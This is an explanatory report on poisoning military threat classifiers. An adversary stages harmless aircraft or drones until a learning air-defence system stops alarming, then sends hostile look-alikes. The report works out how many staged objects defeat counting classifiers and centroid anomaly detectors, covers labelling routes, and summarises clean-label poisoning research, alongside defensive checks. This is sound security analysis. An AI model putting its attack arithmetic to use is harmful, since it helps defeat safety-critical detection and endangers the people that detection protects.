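# Poisoning a military threat classifier with staged harmless objects

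## How a military system decides that an object is hostile, and where it learns

Air defence and coastal surveillance systems watch for aircraft, drones and boats and try to identify the dangerous ones. They do this with a threat classifier, a model or rule that turns sensor measurements of an object into an identity such as hostile, neutral or friend. Some threat classifiers keep learning from what their sensors record, and an adversary can exploit this. The adversary sends harmless objects, called staged objects, past the sensors until the system treats objects of that kind as no threat, and then sends hostile ones that look the same. The period in which only staged objects appear is the staging phase, and the later use of hostile look-alikes is the strike. This is a form of data poisoning, which means influencing what a model learns by controlling some of the data it learns from.

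No known public report describes this attack on a fielded learning system. The evidence comes from other systems, such as spam filters, intrusion detectors and image classifiers, and from wartime cases in which people grew used to harmless activity. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists targeting and surveillance pipelines among the systems exposed to data poisoning. But the four cases it presents first involve a chatbot, web-scraped datasets, a propaganda network and a medical dosing model, not a radar.

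### From a radar return to an alert

A small aircraft flies low and slowly towards a coast. A shore radar sends out pulses and picks up a faint echo. A single echo could be a bird or a wave, so software links the echoes from successive sweeps into a track, the running record of one object's positions. It uses the track and the echoes to compute the object's speed, height, strength of reflection and route. These measured properties are the features that the classifier uses. Other sensors supply more features. An interrogator sends a coded radio query, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which only the defender's own side should be able to answer, and the aircraft does not reply.

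Matching evidence to the right track is a separate problem. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, describes an adversary and a civilian whose tracks cross. After they separate, nobody can tell which earlier evidence belongs to which object, so software that represents its uncertainty accurately has to treat both identities as doubtful until new evidence identifies one of them. Farrell also notes that the confidence a crew needs before engaging depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that govern the use of force. An aircraft with the same features can therefore be treated differently in peacetime and in war.

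The next step turns evidence into an identity. Bodenmüller, in *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, sets out a standard process that already runs in airborne reconnaissance systems and in naval and ground-based air defence. Each source makes a declaration, such as "no IFF reply". A stored table supplies the probability of that declaration for each class of object, for example own forces, enemy forces and non-aligned. The software multiplies these probabilities across sources, then applies Bayes' theorem:

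P(class | evidence) = P(evidence | class) × P(class) ÷ the sum of the same product over all classes

P(class) is the prior, the probability of the class before anyone looks at the features. Bodenmüller's term for the set of priors is the "Force Mix Ratio", and it expresses how often one expects to meet each class in the area. The result on the left is the posterior, the probability after the evidence. With invented numbers, the calculation for the silent aircraft looks like this:

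| Class | Prior | Chance of "low and slow" | Chance of no IFF reply | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own forces | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.001 | under 1% |
| Enemy forces | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.029 | about 10% |
| Non-aligned | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.266 | about 90% |

The system can label the aircraft suspect despite a 90% chance that it is harmless. Bodenmüller's process weighs each possible identity by the penalty for being wrong and proposes the one with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose the penalty is 100 for calling an enemy aircraft neutral, 10 for calling it suspect because the crew still reacts late, and 8 for calling a harmless aircraft suspect because a patrol is wasted. "Neutral" then has an expected penalty of about 9.9 and "suspect" about 8.2, so the system proposes "suspect" and raises an alarm. The two expected penalties are equal when the probability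 of an enemy is about 8%, which is the alert threshold above which the system raises an alarm. This aircraft is only two percentage points above the threshold, so a modest change in any of the learned numbers would have prevented the alarm.

The costs can also change. Bodenmüller provides for separate cost tables when the alert state rises from peace to tension, or when an object enters a self-defence zone. The system's output is usually advice. *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, by Stroscher and Schneider, describes a prototype for airborne objects that gives the operator a recommendation and an explanation.

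### The identities, and why the usual result is "neutral"

The labels themselves come from NATO. *MIL-STD-2525D*, the US Department of Defense standard for map symbols, takes its definitions from the NATO agreement STANAG 1241:

| Identity | What puts a track in the category |
|---|---|
| Friend | It belongs to a declared, presumed or recognised friendly nation, faction or group |
| Assumed friend | Its characteristics, behaviour or origin suggest a friend |
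| Neutral | Its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality indicate that it neither supports nor opposes friendly forces |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated it but not identified it |
| Suspect | Its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality make it potentially hostile |
| Hostile | Its characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate a threat |

A track that nobody has yet evaluated counts as "pending". Even "hostile" does not by itself give permission to shoot.

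A track can be labelled "neutral" on its behaviour alone, but "friend" means that it belongs to the defender's side, which normally has to be established by positive identification, such as a correct coded reply. A successful staging phase therefore normally ends in "neutral", or in "no threat" if the classifier has only two outputs. Repeated flights by slow, harmless aircraft are evidence that slow aircraft of this kind do no harm, but not of whose side they are on. In the toy calculation, the probability of "own forces" likewise falls from a prior of 20% to below 1%, because the defender's own aircraft rarely fail to answer.

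This argument is weakest for "assumed friend", because behaviour can be enough to earn that label. An adversary might aim for it by imitating the defender's own flights, but there is little reason to try, because "neutral" already prevents an alarm and requires a less exact imitation.

NATO's definitions use the term "zombie" for a suspect air track that obeys air traffic control rules or follows a recognised traffic pattern. The track stays suspect because ordinary-looking behaviour can mislead. A learning classifier has no such category unless its designers build one in.

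### Three kinds of classifier

The simplest threat classifier is a set of written rules. A rule might classify any low, slow aircraft as suspect if it flies outside the civil corridors and gives no IFF reply. Rules remain useful alongside more elaborate methods, and Bodenmüller recommends them when the expected costs are too close to decide a case.

Probabilistic systems combine evidence as in the table above, but they differ in how they handle an object that fits none of their classes. Farrell illustrates this with a well-known puzzle. One doctor puts a patient's headache at 99% migraine and 1% stroke, and another puts it at 99% allergies and 1% stroke. Standard Bayesian combination, like the related Dempster-Shafer method, gives a 100% probability of stroke, because stroke is the only diagnosis that both doctors allow. Farrell prefers the transferable belief model, which gives stroke 0.01%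 and puts the remaining 99.99% on "none of these". In air defence, a system that must choose from a fixed list will put an unfamiliar type of drone in the closest class, even if the fit is poor, whereas a system with an open list can report that nothing fits. Staging can still work against either design, because after enough harmless visits the drone is no longer unfamiliar.

The third kind is a trained network. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes the general scheme. Engineers collect labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, to reduce its errors on them. The trained classifier divides the space of possible features into regions, one per class, separated by decision boundaries. Adding training examples near a boundary can move it. If the training set gains several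 hundred small, slow aircraft labelled "harmless", the harmless region will probably grow to cover more small, slow aircraft.

### Where live data gets in

Everything in the attack depends on one condition: something in the system must change in response to live data. Four things commonly can.

- The weights of a trained network change when engineers retrain it on recent recordings, or when it learns continuously.
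- Priors change if someone re-estimates them from recent traffic. Bodenmüller treats the Force Mix Ratio as information fixed in advance, and in that form staged flights leave it alone. A unit that refreshed the ratio every month from its own logs would let them in.
- Filters discard returns before classification, for instance to remove birds. If a crew widens a filter because small slow returns keep proving harmless, a hostile aircraft may never even become a track.
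- A signature library holds the recorded reflections or radio emissions of known types. A new entry marked "civil drone, harmless" will match whatever else looks like that drone.

So a rule-based system is exposed as well, if people keep adjusting its thresholds and filters to suit what they see.

It is not publicly known how common such updating is in fielded air defence. The best general statement is in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, a group of US defence officials and contractors. The paper says that designers frequently intend AI systems to learn after deployment, through periodic retraining or online learning (continuous training on incoming data). It names data poisoning as a threat and mentions that an adversary might feed deceptive data to a military decision aid. Because it covers defence AI as a whole, it suggests that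 such updating is plausible in air defence but does not show that any particular radar network is updated this way.

A classifier is worth updating because traffic, weather and equipment all change. This drift, a change over time in the objects or in what their features imply, makes an old model worse. Industrial plants offer a closely comparable case. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes how plant operators often retrain their attack detectors on operating data because the plant's normal signals drift. Researchers have proposed an attack that exploits this retraining. The attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during training, so the detector learns to treat them as normal and later misses real attacks.

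Staged flights cannot poison a deployed model while its weights, priors, filters and library are all frozen, no matter how many flights there are. They can still affect the next version if engineers train it on recordings from the same coast. The operators also learn, and after watching forty harmless aircraft they may react more slowly to the next one, whatever the software displays.

### The attack in steps

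1. The adversary picks a kind of object that exists in both harmless and hostile forms, with features that the defender's sensors cannot easily tell apart.
2. During the staging phase the adversary sends only the harmless form. The defender's system records each visit.
3. The recordings acquire a harmless label, whether from a human analyst, from the outcome of the visit or from the classifier itself.
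4. The defender updates the system, and the estimated probability that such an object is hostile falls below the alert threshold.
5. In the strike, the adversary sends the hostile form. The system assigns it the identity that it has learned for the harmless one, and no alarm follows.

Step 4 is the only step that the defender performs deliberately, and the attack fails without it. The attack also fails if the classifier uses a feature that distinguishes the hostile form from the harmless one. For example, a heavier aircraft may fly differently or reflect more strongly.

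Bodenmüller's process warns the operator when the sensor evidence points strongly to a class with a very low prior. If staging has driven the prior for enemy aircraft close to zero, a fast jet with a hostile radar would still trigger this warning, but the strike aircraft would not, because the adversary chose one whose sensor evidence also looks harmless.

*Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, an entry by the US research organisation MITRE, is the closest match in a public catalogue of attack techniques. It describes an adversary who taints the training data of a monitoring system, waits for the new model to arrive as a routine update, and then presents the profile that the tainted data primed the model to miss. One listed variant, biased sampling that suppresses rare but critical signatures, is close to what staged flights do. The entry covers systems that monitor telemetry, radio fingerprints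 and commands for signs of intrusion, and it cites no incident.

Hershkovitz argues that an attacker need not breach a classified system or touch a deployed model to poison it; it may be enough to leave corrupted material where a future system will collect it. The same argument applies to a coastal radar, which collects its data from the open air in front of it.

### Its place in the taxonomy

The vocabulary for such attacks goes back to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), which sorts attacks on learning systems along three axes, using a network intrusion detector as its example.

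The first is influence. A causative attack, such as staging harmless objects, alters the training process through the training data. An exploratory attack looks for weaknesses in the finished learner without altering its training.

The second is the kind of security violation. An integrity attack gets hostile input classified as normal, so the system misses threats. An availability attack causes so many errors of all kinds that the system becomes unusable. Staging is an integrity attack, and the adversary wants the rest of the system to keep working well because a surge of false alarms would prompt an investigation.

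The third axis is specificity, which Barreno and colleagues treat as a continuous range from attacks aimed at a single chosen input to attacks that seek any error. Staging falls in between because it targets one kind of object, such as every small slow aircraft on a certain approach, without changing how the classifier treats fast jets.

Barreno and colleagues also pointed out that online learning has a particular weakness, because an adversary can influence how the learner changes over time. They warned that gradual attacks of this kind may be hard to detect. They reasoned their way to these points and did not test them in an experiment.

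In NIST's current terms, staging is data poisoning with the aim of an integrity violation. It combines two narrower categories. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels, which NIST considers realistic wherever an outside party does the labelling. In subpopulation poisoning, the attacker targets an entire group that shares certain features. Staging is an unusual case of both. The subpopulation attacks that NIST describes rely on false labels or algorithmically optimised samples, and clean-label attacks usually involve subtly altered samples. A staged aircraft needs no alteration, and its label is true. The adversary misleads the model by choosing which aircraft of that kind the sensors observe.

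NIST classifies the industrial detector attack as availability poisoning, although it causes the detector to miss attacks. It would be an integrity attack in the scheme of Barreno and colleagues.

### Evasion, decoys and hidden triggers

In evasion, an adversary alters the input to a model and leaves the model itself unchanged, for example by reshaping a hostile drone so that the current classifier labels it a bird. Miller and colleagues recount early work on spam filters, which were open to both evasion and poisoning. Spammers could evade a filter by adding words typical of legitimate mail to their spam. They could also poison it by sending legitimate-looking messages from a blacklisted address. The filter learned from those messages as examples of spam, which corrupted it. This attack attached a hostile label to innocent features, which is the opposite of what staging does.

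In principle, the defender can test a suspected strike simply by running the recording through the version of the classifier from before the staging phase. If the old version raises an alarm and the new one does not, the updates caused the miss. If neither raises an alarm, the object would have gone undetected even without the updates, and the case is evasion. The defender must have kept the old version to run this test.

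The same cheap drone could serve as an ordinary decoy or as a staged harmless object. A decoy works by being taken for a threat. It draws fire, uses up interceptors or distracts the crew, and its effect mostly ends when it is gone. A staged object succeeds when the defender concludes that it is harmless, and its effect remains in the updated system after it has flown home.

Backdoor poisoning is the known attack most similar to staging. The attacker plants training examples that carry a trigger, such as a small patch in an image, and the trained model then misclassifies any input with that trigger but otherwise behaves normally. Triggers can also be physical objects, and NIST cites work that used sunglasses and earrings to poison face recognition. NIST also describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. Staging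 appears to require both as well, since the adversary supplies the harmless aircraft and the hostile one. But staging has no secret trigger. The model responds to the object's ordinary features, which are its speed, size and route, so it treats any aircraft that shares them the same way, including one sent by a third party. A defender who searches the training data for a hidden pattern will therefore find nothing unusual in any single recording.

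## How harmless objects change the decision: the arithmetic

The alert threshold for the silent aircraft came from comparing expected penalties. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, turn that comparison into a general formula for a choice between two answers, here "alarm" and "no alarm". If p is the probability that an object is hostile, silence has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss) and an alarm one of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm), so the alarm is worth raising when

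p ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the alert threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.10.

The formula should include only the difference the alarm makes. If a hostile drone does 10 units of damage when the system misses it, and shooting it down still costs 1 unit, the cost of a miss is 9. The formula also needs accurate probabilities. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that classifiers that multiply pieces of evidence as if they were independent tend to give estimates too close to 0 or 1, although they usually rank objects in the right order. Bodenmüller's fusion process multiplies evidence this way. A defender with such a system would do better to find the threshold by testing on past data, and the exact counts below would then change.

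Ling and Sheng also point out that doubling the ratio of hostile to harmless objects changes decisions exactly as doubling the weight given to a miss would. An adversary who lowers the estimated share of hostile objects from 0.30 to 0.10 therefore achieves as much as one who persuades the defender that a miss is only 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Counting objects of one kind

A simple classifier might estimate the probability that an aircraft is hostile as the fraction of similar aircraft in its records that were hostile. If it has records of 100 small, slow, low-flying aircraft and 30 were hostile (all numbers here are invented), its estimate for the next one is 0.30. That is three times the alarm threshold of 0.10, so every aircraft of this kind raises an alarm.

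The adversary now sends staged objects. Each adds one to the total and leaves the 30 hostile records in place and correctly labelled, so after m staged objects the estimate is 30 ÷ (100 + m). After 200, the estimate is exactly 0.10 and the alarm still sounds. After 201, it is 30 ÷ 301, or about 0.0997, and the alarms stop for every aircraft of this kind.

The alarm stops once harmless records outnumber hostile ones by more than nine to one, the same ratio as the costs. Cancelling 30 hostile records takes more than 270 harmless ones. The classifier already had 70, so the adversary must add more than 200. For each further hostile record, the adversary must stage nine more objects. If the defender had 1,000 records in the same proportions, the alarm would still sound after 2,000 staged objects.

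### Forgetting

Forgetting removes most of that advantage. Suppose that each new observation reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 1%. The 100 records start with a total weight of 100. Each new record removes 1% of this and adds a weight of 1, so the total stays at 100. If only staged objects arrive, the hostile part shrinks by 1% each time, and the estimate after m objects is 0.30 × 0.99^m. It first falls below 0.10 at the 110th object.

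That is a little over half the number needed without forgetting. The gap is far larger when the classifier has a long history. With 1% decay, its effective memory is about 100 objects, so 110 staged objects are enough whether its history holds a hundred records or ten thousand.

With a sliding window that keeps only the latest 100 objects, the order of the old records also matters. The estimate drops below 0.10 once 21 of the 30 hostile records have left the window. That takes 21 staged objects if the hostile records are the oldest, about 70 if they are evenly spread, and 91 if they are the newest.

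### Genuine traffic, and what happens without it

Staged objects usually appear alongside genuine ones. Suppose that four genuine aircraft of this kind appear each week and that 30% of them are hostile, an average of 1.2 a week. If the adversary adds s staged objects a week, the long-run estimate is 1.2 ÷ (4 + s). This is below the 0.10 threshold only if s is greater than 8, so an adversary who sends eight or fewer a week cannot bring the long-run estimate below the threshold, however long the campaign lasts.

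Forgetting leaves this limit where it is. It changes how quickly the estimate approaches its long-run value:

| Staged objects per week | Long-run estimate | To cross 0.10 with 1% decay | To cross 0.10 with no forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.092 | 25 weeks, 227 staged objects | 200 weeks, 1,800 staged objects |
| 16 | 0.060 | 9 weeks, 143 staged objects | 25 weeks, 400 staged objects |
| 36 | 0.030 | 3 to 4 weeks, 121 staged objects | 7 weeks, 257 staged objects |

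A fast campaign needs fewer objects in total, because fewer genuine attacks arrive in the meantime to push the estimate back up. It is also easier to notice, since thirty-six extra aircraft a week on a route that normally has four could set off a drift alarm monitoring the same traffic.

The limit of eight staged objects a week applies to the estimate's long-run average. With an effective memory of 100 objects, each genuine hostile arrival raises the estimate by almost 0.01, and chance alone typically moves it about 0.02 either way. At six staged objects a week, the long-run average is 0.12, but the estimate would be below 0.10 roughly a fifth of the time, and the adversary would have to guess when.

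In peacetime the 1.2 becomes zero, and so does the long-run estimate, for any number of staged objects. If four genuine harmless aircraft arrive each week and no adversary is involved, a classifier with 1% decay stops raising alarms after about 28 weeks, and one with no decay stops after about a year. An adversary who staged four more objects a week would only speed this up, cutting the 28 weeks to 14. In wartime, the enemy's own attacks protected the classifier by supplying hostile examples.

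### A detector that measures distance from an average

Some detectors have no hostile class and learn only what ordinary traffic looks like, flagging anything too different. The simplest version averages the features of n ordinary objects, draws a sphere of fixed radius R around that average, and flags whatever falls outside. The detector adds an object to the average only if it falls inside the sphere.

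Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph analysed this design in 2006. It grew out of a detector for e-mail viruses. Nelson (2010) admits in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* that its designers had never considered that an attacker might contaminate the training data.

Suppose the adversary wants the detector to accept an object that lies a distance D outside the sphere. To achieve this, the adversary has to move the average by D towards that object. The adversary sends objects that lie just inside the edge of the sphere, on the side facing that object. The detector accepts each one and the average shifts slightly, so the next one can lie slightly further out. Sending the desired object repeatedly would not move the average, because the detector flags it and leaves it out of the average.

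When the detector holds k points, one such object moves the average by about R ÷ k. The steps therefore get smaller as the memory fills up: R/(n+1), then R/(n+2), and so on. After m objects they add up to at most R × ln(1 + m/n). Setting this equal to D and solving for m gives the minimum effort:

m ≥ n × (e^(D/R) − 1)

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved this result again by another route and then asked what happens when the memory has a fixed size. In the simplest case each new point takes the place of an average old one. The divisor stays at n, every step has the full length R ÷ n, and the adversary needs only n × D/R objects. For n = 100:

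| Distance of the target outside the sphere | Minimum objects, all points kept | Objects needed, memory of 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 R | 11 | 10 |
| 0.5 R | 65 | 50 |
| R | 172 | 100 |
| 2 R | 639 | 200 |
| 3 R | 1,909 | 300 |

The exponential formula is reassuring only for distant targets, where D is large. An adversary who stages harmless objects picks a hostile form that resembles them, so D is small and the values in the two columns are nearly equal.

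Kloft and Laskov's experiments were in this range. They used real requests to a web server as ordinary traffic and 20 real software exploits as targets. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the sphere. An attacker who controlled all new data had to replace between 2% and 35% of a 250-point memory to get an exploit accepted. In that test, the detector deleted the most similar stored point to make room for each new point. In separate simulations, the attack still progressed at a steady rate under this rule, and with many features the rule resisted the attack less well than the simple rule did.

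The attacks on web traffic moved at about half the theoretical speed because it is hard to construct a valid web request with exactly the desired features. An adversary would probably find it even harder to produce the desired features with real aircraft, because the method requires a series of harmless objects with intermediate features.

The exponential bound assumes that the attacker controls all new data, which Nelson calls unrealistic. This exaggerates the threat, since an attacker who controls less of it would need more objects than the formula gives. The bound also assumes that flagged objects never enter the average, which understates the threat. If an operator checks each flagged aircraft, finds it harmless and adds it to the training data, the adversary can skip the intermediate steps and send look-alikes of the strike aircraft from the start. A target at 3R then takes 300 objects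 instead of 1,909, even if the detector keeps every point. With 1% decay it takes 138.

### Ceilings on the attacker's progress

Kloft and Laskov also considered an attacker who supplies only a fraction ν of the incoming data. Each attack object pushes the average outwards by R/n. Each ordinary object pulls it back, and the pull grows with the distance that the average has already moved. The two balance at a displacement of

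R × ν ÷ (1 − ν)

which is simply R times the ratio of attack objects to ordinary ones. A 5% share can move the average by 0.053 R, a 20% share by 0.25 R and a 50% share by R. More time does not help the attacker past that point. By this formula the 20 exploits needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of traffic. In a simulation with the most demanding exploit, the attack failed at a 14% share and succeeded at 16%, so the prediction of 15.2% was close.

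The ceiling depends on several assumptions:

- Each arriving object has the same independent chance of coming from the attacker.
- Ordinary traffic does not drift, and its average coincides with the detector's original centre.
- The detector goes on accepting every ordinary object, even after the sphere has moved.

It is also a limit on the expected displacement. A detector with a small memory can wander past it by chance.

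The last assumption in the list is the least realistic. As the sphere moves, some ordinary objects fall outside it, the detector flags them, and they stop pulling the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore drop that assumption and add a safeguard: if the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α, the detector returns to its original state. The ceiling becomes

R × (ν + α(1 − ν)) ÷ ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With a 5% share and a 0.5% limit on false alarms, this is 0.058 R, barely higher than before. The proof now also requires ordinary traffic to be spread symmetrically around the centre along the direction of the attack. Web traffic may not meet this condition, though the predictions matched the experiments well.

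On a coast with little air traffic, both limits are hard to enforce. Nine staged aircraft against four ordinary ones is a 69% share, which puts the ceiling at 2.25 R. The false-alarm rate is also hard to measure. Kloft and Laskov suggest collecting data for a period such as 24 hours before each update, which is enough for a busy web server. At four aircraft a week, a radar takes about a year to record 200 ordinary aircraft, and one false alarm among 200 is already a rate of 0.5%.

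The distance detector does have one advantage over the counting classifier. Ordinary harmless traffic pulls its average back, and that traffic continues in peacetime. The protection weakens when the traffic thins out, for example if airlines start to avoid a tense region.

Barreno and colleagues cite an older, more general limit of the same form, proved by Michael Kearns and Ming Li. A learner that must keep its error rate below ε can in general tolerate an adversary who controls at most ε ÷ (1 + ε) of its training data, or about 4.8% for an error rate of 5%. Kearns and Li's adversary could also falsify labels, so a defender who faces only correctly labeled staged objects may be able to tolerate more.

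### True data and a false assumption

The data and the calculation in the counting example are both correct. Of the 301 aircraft on record, 30 were hostile. If the next one were a random draw from the same mix, the classifier would be right to stay silent, by a small margin. Silence would have an expected loss of 0.897 and an alarm 0.900, where one false alarm is a loss of 1.

The error is in assuming that future aircraft will resemble past ones. Statistical learning usually makes this assumption, called stationarity, which Barreno and colleagues define as future data having the same distribution as the training data. Elkan calls it one of the most fundamental assumptions in machine learning research, but Kloft and Laskov write that it plainly fails against an adversary. They add that methods designed for changing data do not necessarily solve the problem, because they treat the change as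 random while an adversary chooses the worst one. In a staged campaign, the attacker decides whether the next aircraft is hostile. The attacker waits for the estimate to fall and then strikes, partly because it is low.

This is why the usual remedies for bad data do little. A search for false labels finds none, and collecting more recordings during the staging phase makes the estimate worse. Measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem either. Ling and Sheng note that when one class is very rare and the only aim is accuracy on data like the training data, it is often correct to put everything in the common class. If the coast is peaceful until the day of the strike, a classifier that calls everything harmless makes no errors before then.

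A defender can add the missing possibility by hand. Let q be the probability that the next aircraft belongs to a strike, and let e be the estimate from the records. The probability that the aircraft is hostile is then q + (1 − q) × e. Even if staging has driven e down to 0.01, an alarm is justified whenever q is at least 9%. The defender cannot estimate q from the records, because harmless flights look the same whether or not a strike will follow, and so needs another source, such as intelligence about the adversary's intentions. A defender who always sets q high will have constant false alarms.

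### Shifting the prior and shifting the boundary

Staged objects lower the classifier's estimate of threat in two ways. They make hostile objects a smaller share of what the sensor sees, which lowers the prior. They also change what the harmless class looks like, which moves the learned boundary between harmless and hostile. The difference matters because many systems update only the prior or only the boundary.

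*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) defines a pure prior shift as a change in the shares of the classes while the features within each class stay the same. Elkan proved a rule for correcting for such a shift. In terms of odds, the rule multiplies an object's old odds of being hostile by the new prior odds and divides by the old prior odds. Staging does not fit the definition, because the added harmless objects are all of the same kind and so change the mix of features within the harmless class.

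To separate the two effects, suppose that the 100 small, slow aircraft are part of a larger set of 1,000 records with 100 hostile objects and 900 harmless ones. Small, slow aircraft then make up 30% of the hostile class (30 of 100) but only 7.8% of the harmless class (70 of 900). Bayes' theorem gives the same 0.30 as before. After staging, the result depends on which numbers the defender updates:

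| What the defender updates | Estimate after 201 staged objects | Staged objects needed to get below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| The prior only | 0.26 | 2,572 |
| The features of the harmless class only | 0.12 | 286 |
| Both | 0.0997 | 201 |

Most of the damage comes through the change in the features, which limits the value of rebalancing the training data. Engineers often rebalance by discarding examples of the common class at random, so that the rare class keeps a fixed share. This cancels the change in the prior but not the change in the features, so it raises the number of objects the adversary needs only from 201 to 286.

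Updating both numbers also hides the attack better. Suppose the records include 21 fast jets, 20 of them hostile. The estimate for such a jet is 95%, and a full update leaves it unchanged because staging has changed nothing about fast jets. Updating only the prior lowers the estimate for every kind of object a little. The jets fall to 94% after 201 staged objects and to 84% after 2,572. Freezing the features therefore bounds updates effectively, but the classifier then never learns what a new type of harmless aircraft looks like.

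Automatic methods for tracking the prior could cause the attack to increase alarms instead of reducing them. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu, 2025) presents one that re-estimates class shares in real time from streaming data, and tests it on standard image collections. Such methods typically infer the shares from the mix of features in unlabeled data, assuming that each class still looks the same. In the example, a small, slow aircraft is 30% likely to be hostile and the average object only 10%. A flood of small, slow aircraft should therefore increase the method's estimate of the hostile share, and the system would raise more alarms. The attack works again once the staged objects enter the training data with harmless labels.

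A trained network usually stores no separate prior, so both effects appear as a shift in the decision boundary. The shift can affect more than one kind of object. Elkan notes that when all classes but one are rare, C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees, often reduces the tree to a single rule that assigns everything to the common class.

### When no measured feature separates the two forms

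How much staging achieves depends on how well the sensors can tell the harmless form from the hostile one. Suppose that the classifier uses a single feature, such as the strength of the radar reflection, which follows a bell curve of the same width for both forms. The hostile form has a higher average. The classifier knows both curves and raises an alarm at a probability of 0.10. Staging reduces the share of hostile objects in the records from 30% to 1%:

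| Gap between the two averages, in standard deviations | Hostile objects missed before staging | Hostile objects missed after staging |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 8% |
| 2 | 5% | 58% |
| 1 | 3% | 97% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

Before staging, the classifier has a low miss rate at a gap of 1 only because it also flags about 80% of the harmless objects. At a gap of 4, the feature is strong enough evidence to outweigh even a very low prior, so staging does limited harm. An adversary will look for a pair of objects near the bottom of the table. The adversary can also choose the harmless objects that most resemble the hostile form, which shifts the harmless curve towards the hostile one and makes the result worse than the table shows.

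At a gap of zero, hostile and harmless objects produce the same measurements, so the posterior equals the share of hostile objects among records of that kind. Before staging, the system raises an alarm for every object of that kind, including the harmless ones, and after staging it raises none. A larger network or more recordings cannot separate them. The defender can still add a sensor that can, keep the prior from falling, or lower the alert threshold. To restore the alarm at an estimate of 0.01, the defender would have to treat a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and the crew would then have to respond to every harmless aircraft of that kind for as long as peace lasted.

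## How staged objects are labelled harmless and enter the training data

In the calculations so far, we assumed that every staged object is recorded as harmless. This could plausibly happen by five routes, which differ mainly in speed and in whether a person looks at the object first. The timings below are rough guesses for an imagined coastal radar.

| Route | What goes in | What changes | How soon | Where a check could stand |
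|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The track, and the fact that nothing happened | Counts and priors, then weights at retraining | Days to months | Between the visit and the label |
| Analyst | A recording and a human judgement | The labelled training set or the signature library | Weeks to months | At review, if reviewers see groups of recordings |
| Pseudo-label | An unlabelled recording and the model's own guess | Weights | At the next retraining | Before retraining, on the guessed labels |
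| Adaptation during use | Raw measurements, with no label | Some weights, or internal averages | Seconds to minutes | Beside the model, in a frozen copy that sees the same input |
| Relaxed filter | A run of false alarms | A filter setting or threshold | Within a shift | At the change of setting |

Researchers have tested the analyst, pseudo-label and adaptation routes on images. No known public experiment has tested outcome labels or relaxed filters in air defence, so the case for those two routes is based on reasoning.

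### Labelling by outcome

A small aircraft flies along the coast and leaves. Because no attack followed, it is recorded as harmless. Software could apply the same rule automatically to every track that leaves the area without incident. This takes almost no work and seems objective, so it is tempting where analysts are scarce.

The harmless label is correct for a staged flight, but labels based on outcomes can also be wrong. A hostile drone that photographs a harbour and flies home has done nothing visible, so it is also recorded as harmless. Such errors reduce the number of staged objects the adversary needs. If 10 of the 30 hostile aircraft in the earlier example were scouts mislabelled this way, the estimate would start at 0.20 instead of 0.30, and the adversary would need 101 staged objects instead of 201 to stop the alarm.

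The labels also become less reliable as the attack succeeds. While alarms still sound, a patrol inspects the aircraft, which provides some evidence for the label. Once the alarms stop, nobody inspects the aircraft, and the only evidence that it is harmless is the absence of damage.

A defender could wait before turning outcomes into labels. A three-month delay gives intelligence about the flights time to arrive, although a patient adversary can wait longer. A stronger check is to store the outcome of a flight separately from the identity of whoever flew it. The system would still record that the aircraft left without incident, but a recording would become a harmless training example only after someone established who flew the aircraft, for instance from a flight plan or a registered owner. This fits Hershkovitz's recommendation that agencies require controls on the origin of data when they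 build a dataset, not only when they deploy the model. The classifier would have far fewer harmless examples to train on, so it would take longer to learn about new civil aircraft.

### An analyst's label

Human review for wrong labels does not catch a staged aircraft, because its label is correct. The best-known demonstration that correct labels do not prevent poisoning is an older paper, *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018). It assumes that an honest expert labels every training image and that the attacker can only contribute images.

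Their first experiment used a classifier that separates dogs from fish. They took a network that others had already trained on a large image collection and retrained only its last layer, on 900 pictures of each animal. The attacker chooses a target, such as one particular picture of a fish that the classifier should later call a dog. The attacker then takes an ordinary dog picture b and alters its pixels slightly to find the image x that minimises

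‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target picture and f(x) is the network's internal representation of an image, the list of numbers the last layer uses to classify it. The first term makes the altered dog's representation resemble the fish's. The second term, weighted by β, keeps the picture looking like a dog to a person, so the expert labels it "dog". Retraining moves the boundary to put the altered picture on the dog side, and the target usually ends up there too because its representation is close to the altered picture's.

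The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials with only one altered picture in a training set of 1,801, or about 0.06% of the set. Accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. Shafahi and colleagues explain that the setting favoured the attacker because the retrained layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training examples. Training could therefore fit every example exactly, including the altered one.

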